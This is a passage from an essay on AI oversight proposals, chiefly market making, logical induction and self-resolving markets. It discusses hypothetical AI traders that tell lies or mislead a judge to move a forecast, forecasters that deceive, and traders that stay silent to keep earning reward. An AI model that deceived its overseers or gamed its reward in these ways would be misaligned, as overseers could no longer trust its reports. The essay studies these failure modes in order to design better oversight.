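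If the trader reveals a random coin each round, each coin changes the judge's answer by 0.5. When N is large, it changes a well-trained forecaster's prediction by almost as much, so the trader earns about 0.5 per round. If the forecaster instead predicted the true count in every round, the trader would earn nothing.

Suppose there are 1,000 coins, 520 of them heads, and ten rounds. The judge will see 5.2 heads on average and add 495 for the 990 coins she hasn't seen. The forecaster's best opening prediction is therefore 500.2, even though it has access to the true count of 520. Over the ten rounds, the trader earns about 5. Neither model's statements were false, and the judge reasoned sensibly about a random sample.

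Hubinger first replied that this trader isn't myopic. Shah disagreed, describing a trader that sometimes reveals a random coin and otherwise says nothing, and a forecaster that has learned to predict this as well as possible. The trader expects a positive reward in each individual round, which is better than the zero it would get from a forecaster that reports the true count. Hubinger answered that a trader that reasons this way is choosing its habits for their effect on what the forecaster learns. His myopic trader takes the forecaster as it is and picks the message that moves it most. He compared this to causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its choice will cause.

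Shah then asked how anyone would train a trader to be myopic in that sense. Hubinger suggested combining the inspections with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards each step separately, which at least shouldn't discourage myopia. Shah guessed that the process would still fail to reach the truth about the coins, even with unlimited data and model capacity. He thought debate had the advantage because one debater's gain is the other's loss, and training on such games provably converges.

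Hubinger's stricter definition doesn't fix the problem in this example. Suppose a trader that treats the forecaster's current behavior as fixed starts by revealing only heads. The judge ends at 10 + 495 = 505, and the forecaster learns to open there. Revealing tails would now move the judge away from the forecast, so the trader switches to tails, the judge ends at 495, and the forecaster lowers its opening forecast to match. This cycle may continue indefinitely, or the trader may settle on an even mix of heads and tails, with the forecaster opening at 500 and the trader again earning 0.5 per round. Shah also raised the general worry that whenever the forecaster gets good at predicting the outcome, the trader may gain by changing its arguments.

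The true count is unreachable in any case, because after ten coins the judge's answer must be between 495 and 505. A forecaster that said 520 would only increase its loss. So the example has two problems, the judge's limited time and the trader's incentives, and myopia can address only the second.

Christiano's method for counting trees would deal with the first problem. Halving a disputed group of 1,000 coins ten times narrows the dispute to a single coin. Shah made a similar comparison, saying that a debate can follow one disputed branch of a large argument, but the trader has to get everything that matters into the transcript. Hubinger proposed letting the trader cite the forecaster's counts for smaller groups of coins, which helps only if the judge has good reason to trust those counts.

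Giving the judge time to look at every coin would not fix the incentive problem. Once the forecaster opens with the right answer, no argument moves the judge away from it, and the trader earns zero whatever it does. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), a follow-up from the next month, accepts this but still relies on the trader to rule out wrong forecasts, since the trader would have a reason to attack one if it appeared. But when the forecast is right, the trader earns nothing either way, so it could just as well stay silent. The judge would then see no coins and answer N/2, and the forecaster would have to learn to predict that. Shah suspected that a trader would learn to stay silent some of the time, because this keeps the forecaster unsure and lets the trader continue to earn rewards.

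The exchange ended without agreement. Shah said that he might at some point write a simple simulation of the coins to see what happens.

### When the false argument is the better one

Even a perfectly trained forecaster will be wrong if the judge's final view is wrong. If she would still believe a lie after hearing every argument on both sides, the forecast settles on the lie, as Alice and Bob's odds did, and no argument can change it. Hubinger acknowledged that this could happen with his design, as it can with debate.

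His design does better when the judge is open to correction. Unlike Christiano's experts, the trader doesn't have to care about the truth. If correcting a lie would move the forecast, the trader earns money by correcting it, even if the same model told that lie one round earlier.

To help the trader find such corrections, Hubinger borrowed cross-examination from earlier work on debate. Each argument comes with a copy of the trader saved when it wrote the argument. In a later round, the trader can question that copy to look for contradictions, or examine the copy's internal workings for signs that it represented the claim as false.

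Suppose a lie about the spillway's concrete moves the forecast from 40% to 75%, earning the trader 0.35. In the next round, the trader questions the saved copy, exposes the lie, and earns another 0.35 as the forecast falls back to 40%. The prospect of exposure doesn't deter a myopic trader, which ignores the next round, so the deterrent has to come from the forecaster. If lies of this kind always get exposed, they don't affect the judge's final answer, so the forecaster learns not to move in response to them and the trader earns nothing by lying.

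This chain breaks if the later trader can't find the lie, or if the judge still believes it after it is exposed. It also offers little protection against misleading arguments that contain no lie. A trader that honestly overrates a flood model has no lie to reveal, and neither does one that shows the judge ten heads in a row. Hubinger claimed only that the procedure should discourage lies that would get caught, and hoped that all lies would be.

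Cross-examination also leaves the forecaster unexamined, even though people would end up using that model. Hubinger was therefore especially worried about deception by the forecaster, so he wanted the judge to inspect both models.

The model's ability to change sides may matter, since Carro and colleagues' judges benefited from two opposing AI advisers but not from one. Hubinger's judge hears one model that may contradict itself from round to round. She might treat its reversals as a debate or stop trusting it. An experiment with human judges could show which happens.

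### Two implementations

Neither of the two implementations used a human judge. The earlier one, a programming notebook called *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024), showed that openly available language models can play both roles. But it leaves out reinforcement learning and doesn't update the models' weights, so neither model learns from its losses. Holmes called it a toy and did not try to measure whether the scheme works.

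Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, did measure accuracy. (They mistakenly credit Hubinger's original post to Holmes.) They tested 16 language models from three families on questions about common misconceptions, general knowledge and everyday ethics. In each trial, one model played both roles. As forecaster, it gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. As trader, it wrote a one-sentence argument meant to move that probability as far as possible. The forecaster then answered again after seeing the trader's arguments, up to ten times in all. The trial ended early if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another.

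Gho and colleagues found the following average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, from the forecaster's first answer to its last.

| Model family | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | Scruples (dilemmas) | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS (commonsense) | ETHICS (justice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, 5 models | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3, 7 models | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
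| Llama 3, 4 models | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Results varied widely around these averages. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and dataset. Llama's average gain of 5 points on TruthfulQA came mostly from its largest model, which gained 17 points, while the other three gained about 1 point on average. The larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models lost accuracy on four of the five datasets.

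Gho and colleagues found that mid-sized models gained the most, and suggest that larger ones had less room to improve because they started out more accurate. That pattern would be discouraging for a method meant to help people oversee the strongest systems, but it isn't consistent. The largest Qwen model gained 13 points on Scruples, more than any other model.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the trader. The baseline was the model's own first answer, and a model given several attempts might improve without a trader. A fairer baseline would give the forecaster the same number of attempts and no trader. Gho and colleagues report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, but also that debate produced larger gains over its own baseline in some configurations.

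The stopping rule was also loose. Forecasts of 60%, 50% and 42% are within 20 percentage points of one another, so a trial could end while the forecaster was still changing its answer from yes to no. Hubinger's argument for trusting a steady forecast doesn't apply in that case.

The forecaster had no judge to predict, which is the largest departure from Hubinger's design. It answered the questions itself, and Gho and colleagues checked its answers against the datasets' existing labels. Scruples comes closest to providing a judge, because it records what a community thought about each dilemma, but those people never read the trader's arguments. The results are therefore evidence about whether a model becomes more accurate when a copy of itself argues with it, but they don't show whether a forecaster can predict how arguments will change someone else's mind.

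The trader also had instructions not to make anything up. Gho and colleagues say they didn't test deceptive traders, and neither implementation included cross-examination. Neither trained a trader on its reward, so the dispute between Hubinger and Shah over myopia hasn't advanced since 2020. Shah's simulation would be an easy place to start, since it needs only some coins and a judge whose rule fits in one line of code.

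## Can a market consult its own prices without going in circles?

To help the judge with the coins, Hubinger wanted to let the trader cite the forecaster's own counts for smaller groups. A judge who accepts those counts is relying on a model whose training depends on her answers. The dam official in Christiano's market similarly relies on prices that depend on her answers. This works only if some prices stay correct after everyone has reacted to them, and if the judge learns something from them that she couldn't have worked out alone.

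### A contract on its own price

If traders can foresee the noon price exactly, no price matches what the earlier contract is worth, the one that pays $1 if it trades below 50 cents at noon on Friday. At any noon price below 50 cents, such as 30 cents, the contract is certain to pay $1, so the price is too low. At 50 cents or more, it is certain to pay nothing, so the price is too high.

In symbols, let f(p) be the contract's expected payout when its price is p. A consistent price is a fixed point, where

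f(p) = p.

Here f drops from 1 to 0 at p = 0.5 without passing through the values in between, so it has no fixed point.

The paradox goes away if traders are slightly unsure which side of 50 cents the price will land on. Suppose it will be within a hundredth of a cent of 50, but nobody can predict in which direction. The contract then has about an even chance of paying, so it is worth about 50 cents, which is where it trades. If traders thought the price would probably land just below 50, they would buy and push it up. If they thought it would probably land just above, they would sell and push it down. This keeps the price at about 50 cents.

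When the contract depends on a judge, f(p) is the chance that she answers yes after seeing the price p. If small changes in the price cause only small changes in that chance, there is always a consistent price, where f(p) = p. This is because the graph of f starts at or above the diagonal y = p and ends at or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. A judge who distrusts confident prices might say yes with probability 0.9 − 0.5p, which makes the consistent price 60 cents. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about continuous functions, gives the same conclusion for many contracts at once.

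A consistent price may still be uninformative. If the judge says yes with whatever probability the market shows her, then f(p) = p for every p, so every price is consistent.

### A market that no efficient trader can beat forever

The best-developed theory of a market that prices statements about itself is logical induction, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). The paper started from a different problem, which is how to be reasonably uncertain about mathematics. Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might sensibly give a 10% chance that it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this. If the digit is a 7, that follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does, so a perfectly consistent reasoner has to be at least as sure of it as of 1 +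 1 = 2.

The market has a contract for every statement in a formal language, which pays $1 if the statement is true. Each day, a theorem prover adds to its list of proved statements. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell based on the day's prices.

A trader exploits the market if the highest possible value of its holdings grows without limit over time, while the lowest possible value never falls below some fixed floor. The possible values are those the holdings would have under each combination of true and false statements that the proofs so far haven't ruled out. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. Roughly, a trader is efficient if the time it needs to compute its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

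This relaxes an older standard of rationality, under which nobody should be able to sell a reasoner a set of bets guaranteed to lose money. Only a reasoner who knows all of logic could meet that standard, because a bookmaker who knows a logical fact the reasoner doesn't can sell it such bets. Garrabrant and colleagues instead ignore bookmakers who compute too slowly and tolerate losses that stay within a limit.

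They prove that such a market exists by giving an algorithm for it. The algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders, keeps each within a budget, and combines their orders into those of one large trader. It then looks for prices at which this combined trader can't make a profitable trade. For a single contract, let T(p) be the number of shares the combined trader would buy at price p, with a negative number for sales. The algorithm looks for a fixed point of

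p + T(p),

with any result below 0 raised to 0 and any result above 1 lowered to 1. At a fixed point, either the trader doesn't want to trade, or it is buying at $1 or selling at $0, where it can't make a profit. The algorithm has to approximate this point, so on day n it allows the trader a possible gain of at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Over all the days together, these gains add up to no more than $1.

For the contract that pays if its price is below 50 cents, suppose the trader buys 0.5 − p shares. Then p + T(p) is always 0.5, so the fixed point is 50 cents. But if the trader buys one share at any price below 50 cents and sells one at 50 cents or above, there is no fixed point, because the adjusted price is 1 whenever p is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude such traders by requiring every trader's orders to change continuously with prices. Many real traders have a sharp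 cutoff, but the combined orders of thousands of traders with different cutoffs would be close to a smooth curve.

Because a logical inductor can't be exploited, the price of every statement must eventually settle. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever. The market also learns to price true statements near $1 if an efficient program can list them, often long before anyone could prove them. If it kept underpricing them, a trader could buy each one and wait for the prover to confirm it.

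Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. A market that consults its own prices needs something similar, because the judge audits only a few answers and the prices have to serve as forecasts for the rest.

### What the market learns about itself

A logical inductor also prices statements about its own prices, such as "today's price for this conjecture is between 60 and 70 cents". The theorem on introspection shows that, given a series of such statements, one for each day, the market learns to price true ones near $1 and false ones near zero, except when the price they describe is very close to either end of the range. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for a single statement on a single day, because the market may not have learned the pattern yet.

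The market's prices for paradoxical statements approach the threshold that the statements mention. If each day's statement is "today's price for this statement is below 80 cents", the price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will land on. To such a trader, the price looks 80% likely to land just below 80 cents and 20% likely to land just above, so 80 cents is a fair price.

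The market's forecast of its own future prices matters more to a judge who wants to rely on those prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that today's price for a statement comes to match today's expectation of its price on a chosen later day. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) shows that this match doesn't mean the market expects its later prices to be accurate. Suppose a statement trades at 50 cents, and the market expects its later price to be zero if the statement is true and $1 if it is false. The expected later price is 50 cents, as the theorem requires, but the later price would be wrong in both cases.

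A further theorem rules this out. Roughly, given information that it will later price a statement above 95 cents, the market should now price it at about 95 cents or more, even if the statement currently looks unlikely, because the later price counts as evidence.

The theorem needs an exception for paradoxes. Take the statement "next month's price for this statement will be below 50 cents". If the market's only information is that next month's price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it prices the statement at about 50 cents today. If the information shows that the price will be 50 cents or more, the statement is certainly false, and the market prices it near zero. Today's price is then more accurate than next month's, so the theorem requires the market's information about later prices to be slightly blurred.

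These results would give a judge some reason to prefer later prices, which reflect more computation and more proofs. But the results describe how the market relies on its own prices, so a judge outside the market needs a separate reason to think that it prices the questions she cares about.

### HCH as one day of trading

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has connected logical induction to HCH, Christiano's imaginary person who can consult copies of herself. The connection uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the same device. Demski's oracle is bounded, meaning that it limits each program's running time and the number of further questions it can set off, much like giving each copy of the judge an hour and a fixed number of subquestions. An unlimited oracle would be a poor model of HCH because it could immediately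 report the result of any computation.

*Bounded Oracle Induction* turns such an oracle into a market. The oracle takes a program and a number p. It answers yes if the program's chance of outputting 1 is above p, and no if the chance is below p. If the chance is exactly p, it may answer at random.

The oracle's random answers avoid the paradox. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program's own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the chance were above one half, the oracle would answer yes and the program would never output 1. If it were below one half, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1. The only consistent chance is exactly one half, which results when the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability.

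In this market, a trader may look at today's probabilities before it trades, even though those probabilities come from the trades. Each trader spreads $1 over the possible states of the world. If the market gave the true state probability P and the trader put a share T of its dollar there, it gets back

T/P dollars.

A trader that copies the market always gets exactly $1 back. The market's own distribution is mostly a mixture of its traders' distributions, with more weight on simpler programs. If a trader runs too long or might exceed its budget, the market replaces its answer with its own current probabilities. No trader that runs within the time limit can exploit the resulting market.

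However, this bet doesn't reward honest reports. Suppose the market gives two states a 50% chance each and a trader believes the first has a 60% chance. If the trader splits its dollar 60 to 40, it expects to get back 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = $1.04. If it puts everything on the first state, it expects 0.6 × 2 = $1.20. That trade pushes the price in the direction of the trader's belief but doesn't reveal the trader's exact probability. *Bounded Oracle Induction* also conjectures, but doesn't prove, that this market has all the other properties of logical induction, including trust in its later prices.

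Demski thinks of each trader as a strategy for answering questions with the market's help. Some strategies mostly trust the market and adjust its answers slightly, while others work out an answer from scratch. Within one day, every answer already takes account of the others, as in HCH. Unlike HCH, the market can then give more weight the next day to the strategies that did well. In HCH, every copy the human consults is the same person at the same moment, with the same habits and blind spots, and adding another layer of copies just gives HCH again.

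On this view, HCH is one snapshot of a longer process of deliberation, and logical induction is a theory of how that process should continue. Demski wasn't sure the analogy was useful for anything, and didn't know how to define a real person's improved self within it.

One reader contrasted deliberation in HCH with trial and error in logical induction. The reader argued that trial and error eventually works, but optimises for prices that nobody can exploit, which may not be what the person wants. It also gives traders with harmful aims some chances to do damage first. Demski replied that good deliberation should also be hard to exploit, because a person who revises her beliefs sensibly shouldn't be open to endless exploitation. That seems right, but people with opposite values can both meet this standard, so meeting it doesn't ensure that a person keeps her values as she becomes more capable.

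### Adding up four numbers

Even a market with perfectly consistent prices might not help a judge answer harder questions. Shah raised this doubt about Hubinger's scheme in the discussion of *AI safety via market making*. He imagined a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and wants the total of a long list. In a debate, she could get from 1,024 numbers to one in ten halvings, as with the coins. Shah thought that in Hubinger's scheme she would have to see every number, because she would have no reason to believe the trader's claimed total for half the list.

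Hubinger answered that the trader can cite the forecaster's claim about each half instead. The judge follows a strict rule and listens to only two kinds of argument:

1. The total of a list with one number in it is that number.
2. The total of a longer list is z, because the forecaster gives x for the first half and y for the second half, and x + y = z.

Take the list 3, 5, 2, 7. If the forecaster gives the wrong answer for a single number, such as 4 for the list that contains only 3, the trader can point to the number and earn a reward for moving the forecast. So the forecast for a single number is stable only when it is right.

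Suppose the forecaster gives 10 as the total of 3 and 5. The trader cites the forecasts for the single numbers, and the judge adds them and gets 8. The forecast moves and the trader earns a reward, so only 8 is stable. Likewise, only 9 is stable for 2 and 7. For the whole list, the trader can cite only the forecasts of 8 and 9, so the judge can reach only 17. Only 17 is stable, because the trader could earn a reward by moving any other forecast.

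The judge has only added 8 and 9. The same argument extends to lists of eight numbers, then sixteen, and so on, because each total relies on shorter lists whose totals are already right. This is a proof by induction, and it shows that the judge needs only one addition for a list of 1,024 numbers. The same reasoning could work in Christiano's market if every list has some chance of being audited. Audits of short lists would keep their prices right, and the judge could then rely on those prices for longer lists.

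The proof assumes that the judge never strays from her rule. Shah gave an example of an argument that might tempt her to break it. The trader claims to have picked two numbers at random from a list of 100 and got 20 and 30, so the total should be about 25 × 100 = 2,500. In fact the trader chose unusually large numbers, and the true total is about 1,000. If this sways the judge even slightly, the trader can use it to move the forecast away from 1,000. Hubinger expected that a later argument could bring her back to the rule, for instance by reminding her why it works. Shah pointed out that this correction would also have to fit within the transcript.

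It also assumes that the forecasts for shorter lists are already right, and early in training they won't be. If the forecaster gives 12 for 2 and 7, the trader can cite 8 and 12, the judge will endorse 20, and training will push the forecast for the whole list towards 20. Shah thought allowing citations would make training towards wrong answers much more common. Another participant expected correct answers to spread from short lists to longer ones, because a judge who understood the training would trust forecasts about simple cases more.

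How far errors spread depends on the error rate. Adding 128 numbers takes 127 additions. If each addition has an independent 1% chance of error, all of them are right only about 28% of the time. *Predicting HCH using expert advice* similarly concludes that even if an AI predicts a person's answer to a single question as well as one could expect, this doesn't, in general, produce a good prediction of HCH.

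### How hard a question could she settle?

Computer scientists group problems by the resources needed to solve them, and Shah and Hubinger used these groups to compare oversight methods. They assumed a judge who can solve any problem in P, the group of problems a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps, and asked what perfectly trained models could add.

Shah first estimated that market making reaches NP, the problems whose solutions a judge could check quickly, such as a large sudoku grid. Debate reaches PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player in a board game with a limited number of moves can force a win. No short list of moves can prove this, because the first player needs a reply to everything the opponent might do. In a debate, though, the judge has to follow only one line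 of play.

Once the trader can cite the forecaster, market making reaches further. Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* gives these results:

| Group of problems | What it contains | Methods that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | Problems a computer can solve with reasonable memory | Debate |
| EXP | Problems a computer can solve in an exponentially growing number of steps | Market making, HCH |
| NEXP | Problems where a computer could check a given solution in that many steps | Debate with cross-examination |
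| R | Problems that some program always settles eventually | Market making and HCH, both with pointers |

A pointer lets the judge and the models refer to a text far too long for her to read, and she opens only the small part she needs.

The proofs extend the argument about the four numbers to any calculation. Suppose a program would run for a billion steps before outputting yes or no. The judge checks one step, then relies on the forecaster's answer to the question of what the program will output if it continues from there. Each question covers one fewer step than the last, so the chain eventually reaches a case that she can check completely.

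In theory, this makes market making much more powerful than debate. But the comparison assumes models that make no mistakes and a judge who has worked out the right rule for each type of problem. She can trust the answer if she knows the forecaster is perfect, but that doesn't mean she can check it. One reader objected that no physical machine can solve the hardest of these problems in a reasonable time, so no trained model will ever behave as the proofs assume. If so, arguments that a perfect model would be safe don't establish that the real one is. Hubinger suggested treating the proofs as something like analogies that help compare how powerful the methods are in theory.

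### Two wrong sums that support each other

Shah's strongest objection was that false forecasts can support each other. Suppose the forecaster claims that 8 − 5 = 2 and that 2 + 5 = 8. When the judge asks about the subtraction, the trader cites the forecast that 2 + 5 = 8, and she can check that if this were true, 8 − 5 would be 2. When she asks about the addition, the trader cites the subtraction, and that step is valid too. Both claims are false, but each is what she would conclude if she believed the other. Shah's small numbers stand for much longer equations, where she can check each step but not the result.

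Random audits wouldn't break this loop in a self-consulting market. If the audit selects 8 − 5, the judge consults the market about 2 + 5, sees the wrong answer, 8, and concludes that 8 − 5 is 2. A trader who bet on the correct answer, 3, loses money. The loop breaks only if the judge sometimes works out one of the answers in another way, such as by counting on her fingers.

HCH has the same weakness. In another of Shah's examples, a person asks a copy of herself for 2 × 100 to find 100 + 100. That copy asks another copy for 100 + 100. The last copy in the chain can't ask any more questions and guesses 150, and the other copies pass this answer back up to the person. A longer chain doesn't help if every copy breaks the question down in the same way.

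To exclude such loops, the judge needs a way to give each question a whole-number size so that an answer can cite only answers to smaller questions, and she can settle the smallest questions herself. Every chain of citations then ends without returning to where it started. In the summing proof, a question's size is the length of the list. The two wrong sums break the condition because each would have to be smaller than the other.

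Hubinger agreed that amplification through HCH needs this condition too. Without it, more than one set of answers can satisfy the definition of HCH, and the process that selects among them may strongly influence the result. A reader had raised a similar problem in 2018, when Christiano republished his essay *Humans consulting HCH*. In the extreme case, if a person passes every question on unchanged, any set of answers is consistent, just as any price is consistent if the judge copies it.

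For questions that a computer could settle, Hubinger thought the judge could always arrange her subquestions by size, at least in theory. Shah didn't expect a real person to manage it, and compared the claim to saying that the judge could in theory write down a reward that captures everything she wants. He did think it plausible that some other argument would usually break a loop in practice. A true claim has many possible supports, and a false answer would survive only if the forecaster were wrong in the same way about all of them. He wanted to see experiments.

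Debate has an additional defence, because an opponent can point out a short circular argument to the judge. Another participant suggested making debaters give up some of their score each time they pursue a claim further, so that a debater who never reaches a claim the judge can check would lose points. Christiano's attention points would have a similar effect if an expert had to use them up on each new citation. Under either rule, somebody still has to notice which claims never lead to one that can be checked.

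### Questions without smaller cases

Shah's main doubt was that it usually isn't clear what a simpler case would be. Whether the dam can survive a flood of a given size breaks down into questions about water levels and concrete. Whether the water authority should warn the town now or wait for a second survey is harder to break down. The answer depends on whether residents will believe the warning, which depends on what they think of the authority's motives. That in turn depends on when they expect an honest authority to speak up. None of these questions is obviously simpler than the others.

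Ethical questions often have the same structure. The official may defend a general rule, such as warning people about any risk above one in a thousand, because it gives the right result in cases she is sure about. She may then use the rule to decide a case she is less sure about, and use that verdict to refine the rule. This can be sensible, but several sets of rules and verdicts may each be internally consistent. The fact that a market's prices match one set is no reason to prefer that set to the others.

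Loops can be harmless in strategic questions, because expectations can help make themselves true. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes two programs, both called FairBot, that can read each other's code. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. A theorem in logic implies that each finds the proof and both cooperate, instead of waiting for each other forever. Levine suggests logical induction for cases where a program needs to estimate what the other will do before any proof is available. The FairBots' loop is harmless because their cooperation becomes a fact once both have proved it, whereas the strength of a spillway doesn't depend on what anyone has proved or predicted about it.

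Even when a question breaks down into smaller ones, the mistake may be impossible to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a debater who divides a problem into many parts and gives a wrong answer to just one, and neither debater could feasibly work out which. To address this, the paper has the second debater estimate probabilities for the parts instead of solving them. Christiano's tree-counting example avoids the problem because Alice knows every correct figure.

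Prices are also probabilities, but a judge could easily combine them wrongly. Suppose a plan is safe only if 100 claims are all true, and exactly one is false, though nobody can tell which. Each claim is then 99% likely to be true, so its fair price is 99 cents. A judge who saw only these prices and treated the claims as independent would give the plan a 37% chance of being safe, when the correct figure is zero. She needs a price for all the claims being true together, but 100 claims have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of true and false answers, far too many to price one by one.

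### From theorems to a working market

The theorems on logical induction describe a market's long-run behavior. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't stop a market from being a logical inductor, so it could misprice everything for its first million days and still qualify. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on how quickly the market improves are poor. Their algorithm also uses computing power inefficiently and doesn't select which questions to work on. They call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

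The market also needs eventual feedback on whether its prices were right. In logical induction, this comes from a prover that in time proves every theorem and never contradicts an earlier proof. In a self-consulting market, the judge's audited answers would have to take the prover's place. At Christiano's illustrative audit rate of 0.001%, a market that prices 1,000 questions a day would get one answer about every 100 days. The judge might also answer the same question differently at different times. Nobody has proved that the results on introspection and trust still hold with this kind of feedback.

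The guarantee rules out only unlimited profits, so it doesn't prevent a single costly deception either. A trader that spends its whole budget on getting one dangerous plan approved has lost money, so this doesn't count as exploiting the market.

The judge's values can affect the prices only through her answers. One official might accept a spillway that would fail in a once-in-200-years flood, while another requires it to survive anything short of a once-in-10,000-years flood. The same traders could produce a market for each official that no efficient trader can exploit, and the two markets would forecast different answers about whether to approve the plan. If a persuasive adviser changed the first official's standards, a well-functioning market would come to forecast her new answers just as accurately.

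## Can a market be settled by later forecasts instead of the truth?

Audits take the judge's time, and some questions can't be audited at all. In the 2007 book *Predictocracy*, the legal scholar Michael Abramowicz proposed self-resolving markets, which settle bets using their own later prices. These markets could cover questions whose answers arrive very late or never. For example, few traders would tie up money for decades to bet on the climate in 2100, and no event will show whether Hillary Clinton would have won the 2016 election without Russian interference.

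### A price without an anchor

Suppose traders price the claim that the spillway plan is safe, and each Yes contract pays its own closing price. If they all expect it to close at 34 cents, then 34 cents is the right price now. The same reasoning makes 90 cents or any other price consistent, as it did when the judge copied whatever the market showed her.

In an ordinary market, a trader who knows that the plan is unsafe can buy No contracts and wait. The further the price is from the truth, the more she makes. In a self-resolving market, she makes money only if later traders come to agree with her, so she has to predict them while they try to predict each other. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) compares this to the economist John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which entrants win by picking the faces that most other entrants pick.

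Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams still expect such markets to work. Traders need something to coordinate on, and the question is the only thing they can be sure they share, so a convention should arise that they take it at face value and bet on its answer. They point out that stock traders also earn money from later prices, yet share prices tend to follow companies' fortunes. But a share also entitles its owner to part of the company's profits, which gives its price an anchor that a self-resolving contract lacks.

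### Black balls in an urn

To test the idea, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams recruited four students and two professionals to trade on ten imaginary urns. In each round, three of them traded in an ordinary market and three in a self-resolving one, and both groups estimated the share of black balls in the same urn. Once a minute for five minutes, the traders learned the colour of a randomly drawn ball. The markets closed at a random moment one to two minutes after the last draw, so nobody could be sure of placing the final bet. Each trader started with £10 and could gain or lose real money.

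The self-resolving markets had a typical error of 11 percentage points, compared with 18 for the ordinary markets. But almost all of this gap comes from one round, in which the urn held 28% black balls and the ordinary market closed at 72% while the self-resolving one closed at 24%. Without that round, the two kinds of market did about equally well. The ordinary market was closer to the truth in six of the ten rounds. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge that twenty markets are too few to detect a real difference.

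*Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij 2020), a follow-up with the same main title, compared more markets of both kinds. Price movements were significantly more correlated in matched pairs than in random pairs, and the two kinds were practically equivalent in average accuracy.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 ways to pay for answers that nobody can check, and doubts that this result means much. The participants came from an online platform and traded with play money, with a small bonus for the most successful. Very few passed a test of whether they understood the rules. If they didn't know that later prices would settle their bets, they would naturally have traded as in an ordinary market. In the 2018 experiment, four of the six traders could clearly explain the difference two days later. One said it wasn't obvious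 what else to do but bet on the draws and assume others were doing the same.

*Second-Generation Prediction Markets for Information Aggregation* (Slamka, Jank and Skiera, 2012) reports an earlier, less favourable experiment that compared ordinary markets with markets that pay out based on their own prices. According to Lehmann, it had 78 participants and tried three payout rules: the closing price at a random time, the closing price on a fixed date, and an average of all prices weighted by trading volume. All three did slightly worse than the ordinary market, and none beat chance on yes-or-no questions. The ordinary market also did poorly on those questions, so the traders may have had nothing useful to contribute.

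None of these experiments tested the cases that matter most for oversight. Traders watching an urn all have evidence of the same kind and quality, but a hydrologist may know something about a spillway that other traders would neither discover nor believe. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams also gave no trader an outside reason to want a wrong price. They left manipulation to later studies, and thought the slightest sign of it might destroy the convention of betting at face value.

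### Paying against the last forecast

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) tried to design a market with a built-in anchor, so that honesty wouldn't depend on a convention.

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with her own evidence, and gives a probability once.
2. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability.
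3. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else earns more the closer she moved the forecast to the final one, and loses money if she moved it away.

Let q₀ be the forecast before hers, q her own forecast, and r the last forecast. She earns

r log(q/q₀) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

This is the logarithmic scoring rule with the last forecast in place of the true outcome. If she moves the forecast from 50% to 70%, she earns about 0.17 when the last forecast is 80% and loses about 0.17 when it is 40%. The same scheme can run as a market in contracts, where each Yes contract pays 80 cents if the last forecast is 80%.

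The last forecaster has seen everyone else's forecast and has some evidence of her own, so her forecast should be the best informed. Because the market ends at random, she doesn't know that she is last, so she has to allow for the chance that others will follow and that her pay will depend on her accuracy.

In a market that opens at 50%, the organiser's scored payments add up to at most 0.69 units, however many people take part. When one forecaster moves the forecast away from the final one and the next moves it back, the first one's loss pays for the second one's gain. The organiser decides how many dollars a unit is worth, and pays the flat fees on top.

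### Why a lie can pay, and how later evidence stops it

Paying people to agree with a later forecast can tempt them to mislead whoever makes it. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the forecast opens at 50%, and the first forecaster has one of two pieces of evidence, which would lead an honest forecaster to either 49% or 99%. The second and last forecaster has hardly any evidence, so she mostly repeats what the first one tells her.

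Suppose the first forecaster's evidence supports a forecast of 49%. If she reports 49%, the last forecast is also about 49%, and she earns almost nothing because she has barely moved the forecast. If she lies and reports 99%, the last forecaster believes her and also reports about 99%, which earns her 0.64. The two forecasts agree in both cases, but the logarithmic rule pays more for agreement on a confident forecast than on an unsure one.

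Now suppose that many people with good evidence of their own come after her. Between them they learn enough to bring the last forecast close to 100% if the answer is yes and close to zero if it is no, whatever she tells them. Since she believes there is a 49% chance of yes, she expects a last forecast of

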